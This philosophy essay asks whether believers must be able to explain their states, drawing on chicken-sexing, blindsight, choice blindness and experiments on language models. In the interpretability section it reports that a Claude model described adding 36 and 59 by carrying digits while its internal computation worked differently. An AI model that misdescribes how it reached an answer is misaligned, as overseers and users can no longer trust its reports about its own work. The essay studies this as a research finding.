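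The gap between perception and belief matters because Burge allows perception to represent so little. His list for vision includes shape, colour, motion, texture and position, and perhaps food and danger. Ruth can see a flat grey surface with straight edges, but her belief that it is the shutter of a shop draws on concepts. He argues that perception can give her an "entitlement" to believe something, a warrant she doesn't have to be able to state. This would directly answer Sellars's demand that Ruth recognise the authority of her own reports. But Coliva asks which beliefs this entitlement covers. If Ruth sees something small, round and orange, perhaps she is entitled to believe only that it has those properties. If she is also entitled to believe that it is an orange, her perception seems to entitle her equally to believe it is a ball or a candle.

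Schwarz thinks Burge freed perception from intellectual requirements but left every other state subject to them. His example is a jumping spider that looks around carefully and then takes a long detour to reach its prey. It often loses sight of the prey on the way but keeps going, so it seems to represent where the prey is without seeing it. Schwarz says Burge must call this perception, because Burge's account leaves the spider no other way to represent anything. But in the lecture Barcellos translated, Burge allows for non-propositional mental states that come after perception, and he could count the spider's memory of its prey as one of them. That memory would be about the prey, last while the prey is out of sight and guide the spider to it. The main remaining reason not to call it a belief would be that the spider can't use it in general reasoning.

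## People who act on information they cannot explain

We can ask people how they know something, unlike a jumping spider that knows where its prey is, but sometimes they have no answer or give a confident answer that is wrong. Philosophers have used some such examples to argue against articulability requirements. How much these cases prove depends on what exactly the person can't explain.

### Chicken-sexers

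Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, weeks before a young rooster grows a comb. Professional sexers sort about a thousand chicks an hour. Philosophers say that sexers don't know how they do it, and in "Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism" (1998) Brandom added that he had heard they think they use sight but actually use smell. He allowed that a sexer can know a chick is male without being able to give a reason, since other people can treat her reliability as a reason to believe her. But he thought such cases had to be exceptions, because creatures that never regarded anyone as reliable would be more like thermometers than like users of concepts.

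For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. He spent about half a second per chick looking at what sexers call the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead inside the vent. Biederman and Shiffrar noticed that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it was correct. Some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

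To find out how much of the skill this rule could account for, the researchers asked 36 students and staff who knew nothing about chicks to sort 18 pictures. The pictures showed mainly rare and difficult types, and half were of males. About half the novices then spent about a minute reading a page of instructions describing the bead, and all 36 sorted the pictures again. Five professionals also sorted them.

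| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% correct | 84% correct |
| Novices who did not | 59% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | none |

After reading the instructions, the novices also tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The pictures carried no scent, so sight must be enough for much of the skill.

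The novices couldn't have replaced professional sexers, who put their best accuracy with live birds at over 99 per cent. That accuracy comes partly from being able to squeeze an ambiguous bead to see it better. The professionals had also spent years learning rare types, which they seem to recognise individually rather than by the general rule. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes a sexer who said of one chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". So the philosophers' story is partly true. Sexers can say where they look and roughly what they look for, but not always what decided a particular case.

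Horsey argues that acting on information one cannot explain is quite ordinary, because hardly anyone can say which features make them see something as a chair. He also thinks that such judgements depend on separate features even when they seem to come all at once. In experiments by Guy Van Orden, people who had to decide whether a word named a flower often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning the letters into sounds, although readers aren't usually aware of doing this.

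A chick sexer who believes that a chick is male can say so, and she acts on the belief by putting the chick in the tray for males. She may be unable to explain only how she reached the belief. The case therefore counts against the idea, which Alston had already rejected, that people must be able to cite their grounds for each thing they know. But it doesn't show that anyone can have a belief without being able to state it or reason with it.

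Chick sexing may not be a counterexample to Sellars, since sexers can cite their record, much as Alston could cite his record of reading his wife's moods. In the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they knew very well how reliable they were.

### Blindsight

A chicken-sexer knows that she is looking at a chick, but people with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing at all in part of their visual field. They can still answer questions about what is there. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported that a patient called DB, who said he saw nothing on his left, could tell Xs from Os there when he had to choose. Another patient, GY, lost most of his primary visual cortex on one side in a road accident when he was eight. In some conditions he could tell almost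 without error which way something was moving in his blind field. *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?* (2006) reports that DB was better at detecting one kind of faint pattern on his blind side, where he needed a contrast of 8 per cent, than on his sighted side, where he needed 12 per cent.

Most researchers conclude that blindsight patients perceive things without being conscious of them. Phillips notes in *Consciousness and criterion* that Burge takes blindsight as evidence that perception doesn't require consciousness. But in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips argues that the patients do have conscious vision, though it is so poor and strange that they are reluctant to call it seeing.

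His argument relies on signal detection theory. Suppose that a light tends to increase the activity in someone's visual system, but that this activity also varies by chance. To say whether she saw a light, she needs a threshold of activity above which she will say yes. She doesn't need one to say which of two intervals contained the light, because she can pick the interval with more activity. If a light raises the average activity by two standard deviations, and she says yes only when the activity is at least three standard deviations above its average without a light, she will say yes to only about 16 per cent of the lights but pick the right interval about 92 per cent of the time. She would seem almost blind on the first test and almost normal on the second, although both sets of answers depend on the same signal. When Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested GY, they found that he was about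 this cautious in answering yes-or-no questions.

Caution may not explain everything. When GY had to detect stationary stimuli, he did better on the forced choices than his yes-or-no answers predicted, even after the researchers had corrected for his caution. Phillips adopts an explanation that Azzopardi and Cowey suggested, that GY's threshold may shift from one trial to the next, which would make him seem less sensitive than he is. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, ask why the threshold should shift for stationary stimuli and not for moving ones. They suggest that GY has no conscious experience of the stationary stimuli to help him keep his threshold steady.

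Michel and Lau also cite an experiment in which researchers used weaker stimuli on GY's good side, so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported being aware of the stimulus on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so he doesn't seem to have been more cautious about that side overall, but his high bets matched his correct answers less closely there. Phillips replies that people can do a task equally well using quite different experiences. One person may know that a traffic light means stop because it's red, and a colour-blind person because the top lamp is lit. GY's experiences on the blind side may be so unlike normal vision that he applies a stricter standard before reporting them.

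The evidence since then is mixed. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* cites studies in which blindsight seems to disappear when patients rate their experience on a scale instead of answering yes or no. But Michel and Lau point out that in one such study, the patient reported awareness on more than half the trials and still did no better than chance on four of the five tasks. That kind of awareness can't explain why other patients answer correctly.

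Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight people with similar kinds of brain damage, all of whom reported at least occasional experiences on the blind side. One "could sense there was movement" but saw nothing, and another was sure of a picture's colour but not its shape. For seven of the eight, changes in pupil size, blinking and tiny eye movements matched their reports of awareness. This suggests that patients who simply answer "no" may still experience a good deal. But in the main task the patients pressed a key only when they perceived something, so the task couldn't show whether those who noticed nothing would have guessed correctly.

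People with normal vision can also be too cautious in reporting what they see. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) report five studies in which people who said they hadn't noticed an unexpected object could still answer questions about its colour, shape and position better than chance as a group. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips doubts that better measures alone will settle the dispute about blindsight, because the two sides disagree on what the measures show about consciousness.

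Neither interpretation of blindsight refutes the connection principle. If GY isn't conscious of a line, Searle can say that the damage blocks a state that could otherwise be conscious, and if GY is conscious of it, the principle faces no difficulty. Blindsight counts most clearly against a stricter requirement, which hardly anyone has defended, that people must be willing to report what guides them.

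It is also unclear whether GY *believes* anything about what is on his blind side. Navindra Persaud and Cowey showed him a striped patch in either the upper or the lower part of his visual field and asked him to name the part where it was *not*. If he had believed the patch was in the upper part, he should have answered "lower". But when the patch was on his blind side and had high contrast, he wrongly named its actual position 62 per cent of the time. When asked to name its actual position, he was right 64 per cent of the time. So the information influenced his answers, but he apparently couldn't reason from it, which makes it look more like a subdoxastic state than a belief. Phillips suggests instead that GY may have answered in his usual way unless he thought he had *seen* the patch, and he very rarely thought so.

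### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

In 1967 Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters without telling them that the strings followed rules about which letters could come after which. He then told them that there were rules, but not what they were, and asked them to judge whether new strings followed them. In experiments of this kind, people usually get between 60 and 70 per cent right, when guessing would give 50, but they can't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the rules unconsciously. If he was right, this resembles the rule for "singer" and "finger", except that the experimenter knows exactly what the rules are.

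But people may learn something simpler. Suppose many of the strings contain TX but none contains XT. Someone who remembers this can reject any new string with XT in it, and she'll do better than chance even if she knows nothing else about the rules. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters judged new strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. In 1984 Don Dulany and colleagues had asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marked parts were enough to account for how well they did.

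In a 2014 review of unconscious influences on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks set out four conditions for a good test of awareness. The test should be reliable, cover the information people actually use, come as soon as possible, and be sensitive enough to pick up whatever they know. If people are relying on pairs of letters, asking them for the rules of the grammar tests the wrong information. Asking them to state what they know may also miss some of it, since someone might recognise a familiar pair without being able to list it.

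These doubts don't show that people are conscious of everything they have learned. In 2005 Zoltán Dienes and Ryan Scott asked people to say whether each judgement came from a guess, intuition, a rule or memory. Even the judgements they attributed to guessing or intuition were right more often than chance would predict. Dienes and Scott distinguished knowing *that* a string is acceptable from knowing *what makes* it acceptable, and argued that people can be conscious of the first without being conscious of the second. The chicken-sexers were in the same position. (Someone who says she is guessing may only be cautious, so the problem about GY's threshold arises here too.)

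Even if Reber was right, his experiment wouldn't refute Brandom, who thinks people can follow a rule in practice before they can state it. The experiment would be more of a problem for Searle if nobody could become conscious of using the rules, but they fit on a single page, and anyone who has seen them can use them deliberately.

### Wrong explanations

In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

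Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with common-sense theories about what makes people like things. A stranger who hadn't seen the shopper choose might have offered the same explanation. But Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people generally know what they are feeling, attending to or planning. On their view, the shopper knew which pair she preferred and was wrong only about why she preferred it.

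Newell and Shanks thought that a shopper who said she chose the last pair because it seemed the finest might have been right. Shoppers who look at the pairs from left to right probably compare each new pair with the best one so far. If they slightly favour the newer pair when they can't see any difference, they will tend to end up with the one on the right. The last pair would then have seemed the finest to her, and she would have chosen it for that reason. She wouldn't have known why it seemed the finest, but she was asked only why she chose it.

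The experiments that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005 are harder to explain in this way. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they *hadn't* chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of these swaps at the time. The figure rises to about 26 per cent when it includes those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. One participant mentioned liking the woman's earrings, although the woman in the photograph the participant had chosen wasn't wearing any.

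This effect, called choice blindness, extends beyond faces to moral opinions. In 2012 Hall and colleagues gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral questions and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had rated. When the participants discussed their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

Someone who explains a choice she didn't make can't be basing her explanation on the state that produced her actual choice. Her explanation may be as detailed and confident as one she gives for a real choice, so its detail and confidence are poor evidence that she has access to what she is explaining. Giving the explanation may even change what she prefers. In a 2014 study, Johansson and colleagues found that people later tended to prefer the face they had been led to believe they had chosen. But it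 seems clear that the participants made a mistake about their preferences, which would have been impossible if a belief or preference were simply whatever people are disposed to ascribe to themselves.

People aren't always this unreliable. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but had an interviewer help participants describe in detail how they had made some of their choices. Participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps involving those choices. In 2025 Adam Morris and colleagues reported that people who chose between options with several features could say fairly accurately how much each feature had influenced them. Everyday choices are more like these than like choosing between identical stockings, though people may still be less accurate when the real influence is something they would never think of, such as an item's position.

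These results are a problem for the requirement that people be able to give reasons. If any plausible reason will do, participants in the choice blindness experiments meet the requirement even when defending a choice they never made. If people have to give the reason that actually influenced them, they will fail the requirement for many states they surely have. Sellars and Brandom can avoid this problem because they are concerned with justification rather than causes. For them, a shopper who says the last pair is the finest is answerable for that claim, whether or not the pair's fineness caused her choice. But on this view, being able to give reasons doesn't mean that she can look into her own mind and explain what she finds there.

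### Replies on behalf of the requirement

A defender of an articulability requirement can say that some of these states are subpersonal. On this view, the information about the striped patch belongs to a mechanism in GY's brain, so GY himself doesn't have to be able to explain it. This seems plausible if he can't reason with the information. But the defender needs some way to identify subpersonal states other than the person's failure to explain them. Otherwise, no experiment could count against the requirement. A better test would be whether the person can combine the state with other beliefs, but a dog might be able to combine its beliefs in simple ways without explaining any of them.

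The defender can also point out that these people can explain most of their other states. GY can say what he sees on his good side, and the shopper can say why she went out for stockings. The work on choice blindness weakens this reply, because people's explanations sound much the same whether or not they are correct. But the results of Morris and Petitmengin support the defender, since they suggest that people can often say what influenced them when they could notice it.

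If a creature only has to be able to explain *some* of its states, it doesn't matter how many a person can explain. Everyone in these experiments could talk and give reasons, so the experiments neither refute nor support this version of the requirement. To test it, we would need creatures that can't explain anything, such as the dogs and babies discussed earlier.

The chick-sexing study suggests that being able to state a rule may make little difference to a particular judgement. The novices who had read the instructions could state their rule more exactly than many professionals could, but both groups were making the same judgement when they called a chick male, and they tended to get the same pictures wrong.

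## Language models that explain and apply concepts unevenly

A dog cannot explain why it is barking up the oak, but a language model will answer almost any question of this kind. If Ruth tells one that the corner shop closes at half past five and asks whether she can buy bread there at six, it will answer no and explain why. It will also define "closing time" and defend its answer if she objects. If producing explanations were enough to satisfy an articulability requirement, language models would meet it but dogs would not. Defenders of these requirements therefore have to specify whether producing such explanations is the ability they require.

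A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each word, or fragment of a word, is to come next in a text. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely word and adding it to the text. Developers first train the network to predict words in an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further to produce answers that people rate highly. Since human writing is full of explanations, a model could learn to produce good ones that are unrelated to its own states. Similarly, the man in the Chinese room can produce a good explanation without knowing that it is one.

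### A bat in the window

A direct argument against the models comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*:

1. What words mean on a particular occasion depends on certain intentions of the speaker.
2. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.
3. So what they produce has no meaning.

Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so her listeners take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If they are right, her intention helped determine what she said, even though another interpretation was more natural. They extend the point to all words, because any sound or mark could have been used under countless different conventions.

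This condition requires only that Sita mean the animal, not that she be able to explain herself. It is also a condition on words, and it assumes that her intention is already about something. If every intention needed a further intention to settle what it was about, the regress of interpretation would return. Whether a model's internal states are about anything therefore depends on the second premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye base that premise partly on the claim that models learn from text alone, which is no longer true of many of them, and partly on how models process information.

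But the way models process "bat" may help their defenders. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a network represents each word as a long list of numbers. Older systems gave "bank" the same numbers whether the text was about rivers or money, but current ones adjust the numbers to fit the surrounding words. So a model that writes about a bat in the window may already be in one of two states, and which one it is in can affect whether it goes on to mention wings or a wicket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can deny that such a state is an intention, but they would then need to say what it lacks. Sita's case doesn't help with this, since nobody doubted that she had intentions.

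Grindrod agrees that models are not plausible sources of mental intentionality, but he thinks it doesn't follow that their words are meaningless. Speakers rely on a language that already exists. Evans distinguished people who know the bearer of a name, and keep its use going, from people who only pick the name up from them. For example, Ruth can talk about Nino's cousin Giorgi without having met him. Grindrod thinks a model can use names as Ruth uses "Giorgi", though it can't introduce them or sustain their use as Giorgi's family does. He reaches a similar conclusion from Millikan's theory that words get their meaning from functions they acquire over time.

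This argument does not rely on an articulability requirement. It may still skip a step, because Ruth presumably intends to talk about the person Nino talks about, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye will ask what takes the place of this intention in a model. Even if Grindrod is right, he has shown only that a model's sentences can be about Giorgi, not that anything inside the model is about Giorgi in its own right.

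Some philosophers would look outside the system to decide whether it represents anything. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. The network can't explain the score, and the bank can only show her millions of calculations. But the network's developers trained it on old cases until its scores matched those of human assessors, and Cappelen and Dever argue that this kind of training history can give an output its content. On their view, a system that can't explain its score can still represent Lucie as a bad risk. An opponent will say that the score's content merely derives from the assessors.

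### Inferring and being answerable

Brandom's theory looks more favorable to language models, since it explains content by inference and models produce inferences constantly. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, recommend it partly because it begins with language, which lets them stay neutral about whether models have minds. They reject the rival view that meaning consists in truth conditions because it would make what models write meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. This argument won't persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who accept that what models write is meaningless.

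The requirement here is a practical grasp of what follows from what. Models have some of it, but unevenly. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but the celebrity, given the parent, only 33 per cent of the time. Anyone who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can infer that he is her son. Models can make this inference too if the conversation includes the first fact, but they often failed to produce the second fact when only the first appeared in their training data. Brandom can allow for this, since he thinks grasp of a concept comes in degrees.

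Brandom's demand that speakers take part in giving and asking for reasons is harder to apply. Arai and Tsugawa find a source of norms in the later stage of training. People rank several answers to the same question, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and developers then adjust the model towards answers that this network scores highly. But a trainer can also reward a parrot for making the right sounds, so this kind of training doesn't by itself show that a model gives or asks for reasons. In Brandom's scorekeeping, participants also hold one another to what they have said. A model may well point out that Ruth is contradicting something she said earlier, but it is unclear whether it is then holding her to anything or taking on any commitment itself.

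Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that moral responsibility requires the ability to undertake commitments, and that language models lack this ability because they have no intrinsic intentionality and can't regard their actions as their own. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises, and later write a justification for breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. Picking the next word partly at random doesn't amount to choosing it either, just as a person who throws dice to decide what to say hasn't made up her mind.

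Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility, and the absence of intentionality is one of his premises. Even if commitment requires intentionality, a model with no commitments might still have intentional states, as a dog might. He bases that premise on Searle, on the lack of contact between a model's words and the world, and on the way models learn. He says that developers don't use sampling in training, but this is true only of the first stage. In the later stage, the model produces answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. On Dretske's theory, this kind of learning gives a state in a puppy's brain the function of indicating its lead. A follower of Dretske could therefore argue that some states in a model acquire functions too, but would have to show what they indicate.

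Keshet also says that models don't produce their outputs from any standpoint that could endorse or disown them. One experiment counts against the strongest reading of this claim. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026) describes 2025 tests on Claude models made by Anthropic, Lindsey's employer. Lindsey inserted a word such as "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and in the next exchange Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word as an accident. When he repeated the test but also added a pattern of activity associated with bread to the network's processing of the text before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its response therefore depended on whether a matching internal state had come before the word.

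Like the people who defended photographs they hadn't chosen, the model could be tricked into claiming something that wasn't its own. The word was the same in both tests, however, so the model wasn't simply reading it and inventing a story. Keshet can reply that recognising a word as one's own is different from endorsing it. Ruth, for example, can recognise her handwriting in an old diary without still believing what she wrote.

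### A correct definition and a failed rhyme

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When researchers asked it to complete a poem in this scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that it didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this pattern after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

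They begin by asking why exams work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. They define a keystone as a smallest set of questions that no person could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. Answering all of its questions correctly shows that a person understands the concept. It shows the same about a model only if models can't misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do.

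The researchers treated a correct definition as the initial sign that a model understood a concept. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but made many mistakes when using the concepts they had just defined.

| Task after a correct definition | Wrong answers, all models |
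|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | About 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
| Produce an example | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report a rate of 0.55 for the first task, on a scale where guessing scores 1. They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and, separately, to classify what they had produced. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about a third of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length.

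These models could almost always state what a concept is but often failed to apply it, so whether they count as having the concept depends on which ability is required. The chicken-sexers were in the opposite position. The models' results count against treating a good definition as proof of understanding, but Brandom doesn't treat it that way. He would expect a speaker who grasps "rhyme" to tell rhymes from non-rhymes.

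There are several reasons not to conclude that the models had no thoughts about rhyme. No group of people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues support the comparison with people by giving examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. Rhyme is also an odd thing to test in a system that works with fragments of written words and may never have processed a sound. And people can misapply a concept and still think with it. In 1979 Burge described a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false because it is about arthritis, which affects only joints. If GPT-4o had beliefs at all, it could likewise have had mistaken beliefs about rhyme. The error rates also come from models from 2024 and early 2025, which much stronger models have since replaced.

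### Carrying the one

A model can also apply a concept correctly and misdescribe how it did so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated the model with a second network whose components were easier to interpret, then checked their conclusions by altering activity in the original.

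The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92, while the other used something like a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schools teach. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating human explanations but learned to do them in whatever way made its predictions more accurate.

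So the model failed to report how it had reached its answer. But a person who just sees that 6 and 9 make 15 can't say how she retrieved it either. The model's explanation was also a perfectly good *justification*, which is what Sellars and Brandom ask for. Anyone who doubted that the sum was 95 could check it by carrying the 1. What remains doubtful is whether the model was giving a reason for its own answer or writing what usually follows such a question. (The method has limits too. By the researchers' own estimate, it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.)

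In 2025, Lindsey found cases in which a model's report did depend on the state it described. He recorded the model's activity when it was asked to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for "dust". He told the model that he might inject a thought into its processing, sometimes added the pattern, and asked whether it detected anything. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word.

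At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injected thought, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting the patterns didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so the injections weren't just making it agreeable. In one failed trial, with the pattern for "ocean" added, it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

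This looks like a small step towards what Davidson required, since the model can distinguish between having a thought and not having it. Lindsey wanted to know whether the model formed a representation of its own state, rather than merely becoming more likely to say "dust". He offers indirect evidence that it did, but says he hasn't shown it directly. Davidson would require more even then, because detecting a thought doesn't involve understanding that thoughts can be false. Someone who denies that believers need thoughts about their thoughts can accept every result and still hold that a score of 20 per cent, or even zero, doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs, just as a dog might score zero on such a test and still see its lead.

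### Words on the tip of a model's tongue

Searle asked whether a state *could* become conscious, whether or not it ever did. Experiments can now test whether a language model could put a state into words, a question that is similar in form though not about experience. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to find such states. The method calculates how small changes to the activity in each layer of a network would affect the chance of its producing each word, at that point or later, and averages these effects over a thousand texts. The averaging picks out patterns that make a model generally ready to say a word, rather than ones that happen to produce it in a single sentence.

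In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Midway through the copying, the method showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though the model wrote only about the painting. In another test, the model had to continue a passage whose next word should be an adjective. It supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared among the words it was ready to say. When the model was instead asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while it was still reading the same passage. The model evidently used the information in both versions of this test, but it was ready to talk about it only when asked for the part of speech.

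The researchers also split the model's overall pattern for a concept into the part their method picked out, which accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced one part of the pattern for its choice with the matching part for a different sport. The new sport entered the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they replaced the small part, and in 5 per cent when they replaced the rest.

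If representing something required only being ready to put it into words, some of the model's states would qualify and many would not. The information about adjectives resembles the rule for "singer" and "finger". Stich could call this information subdoxastic, while a stricter theorist would say it had no content until someone asked the question.

Searle would object that none of this concerns experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience. They study the states Block described as available for reasoning and report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) hold that being conscious of something is just this kind of general availability. They still urge caution about comparing the model with a human mind, since the model has no body, no lasting memory of events and hardly any activity that continues by itself.

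A more basic doubt is that "ready to put into words" here means only "likely to cause a word", which is also true of the state that makes a parrot say "red". If anything distinguishes the model's states, it is that the same state also affects the model's inferences.

### One part in several places

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks would have trouble with recombination, and for a long time the evidence supported them. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice" and "jump", but the networks almost always failed on "jump twice". In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a network could combine newly learned words about as well as people if it had first practised on many small invented languages. Fodor and Pylyshyn had never denied that a network could be made systematic, but they asked why thought has to be systematic if networks could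 just as easily be unsystematic.

These tests covered only the networks' outputs. Researchers can now replace a representation inside a model and see what changes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it first represented Texas and then answered Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, taken from a sentence about Oakland, it answered Sacramento.

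Gurnee and colleagues went further in 2026 by putting the same replacement to work in several tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and they replaced its verbalizable representation of Spanish with one of French. Dehaene and Naccache describe what followed:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
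| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |

We would expect the first three rows if the model had a separate part for the language that could combine with whatever it was asked. If the model had memorised whole answers, each answer would have needed a different change. The last row shows that the model also had information about the language in some other form, which kept it writing Spanish while it answered as if the text were French, something Ruth would find hard to do.

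This meets Carruthers's condition, that some of a creature's concepts recombine with some others, better than it meets the strict Generality Constraint. Three questions about one pair of languages test only a few of the possible combinations. Some combinations are also harder to produce than others. In the earlier study, the researchers sometimes had to insert a replacement for Texas more forcefully when the replacement wasn't an American state. A follower of Evans will add that producing "Franc" doesn't show that the model knows what it would be for France to have had that currency.

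Carruthers also requires desires that combine with beliefs to produce action. The swap experiments show parts that combine to determine an answer, but they weren't designed to test whether the model wants anything that the answer would help it get.
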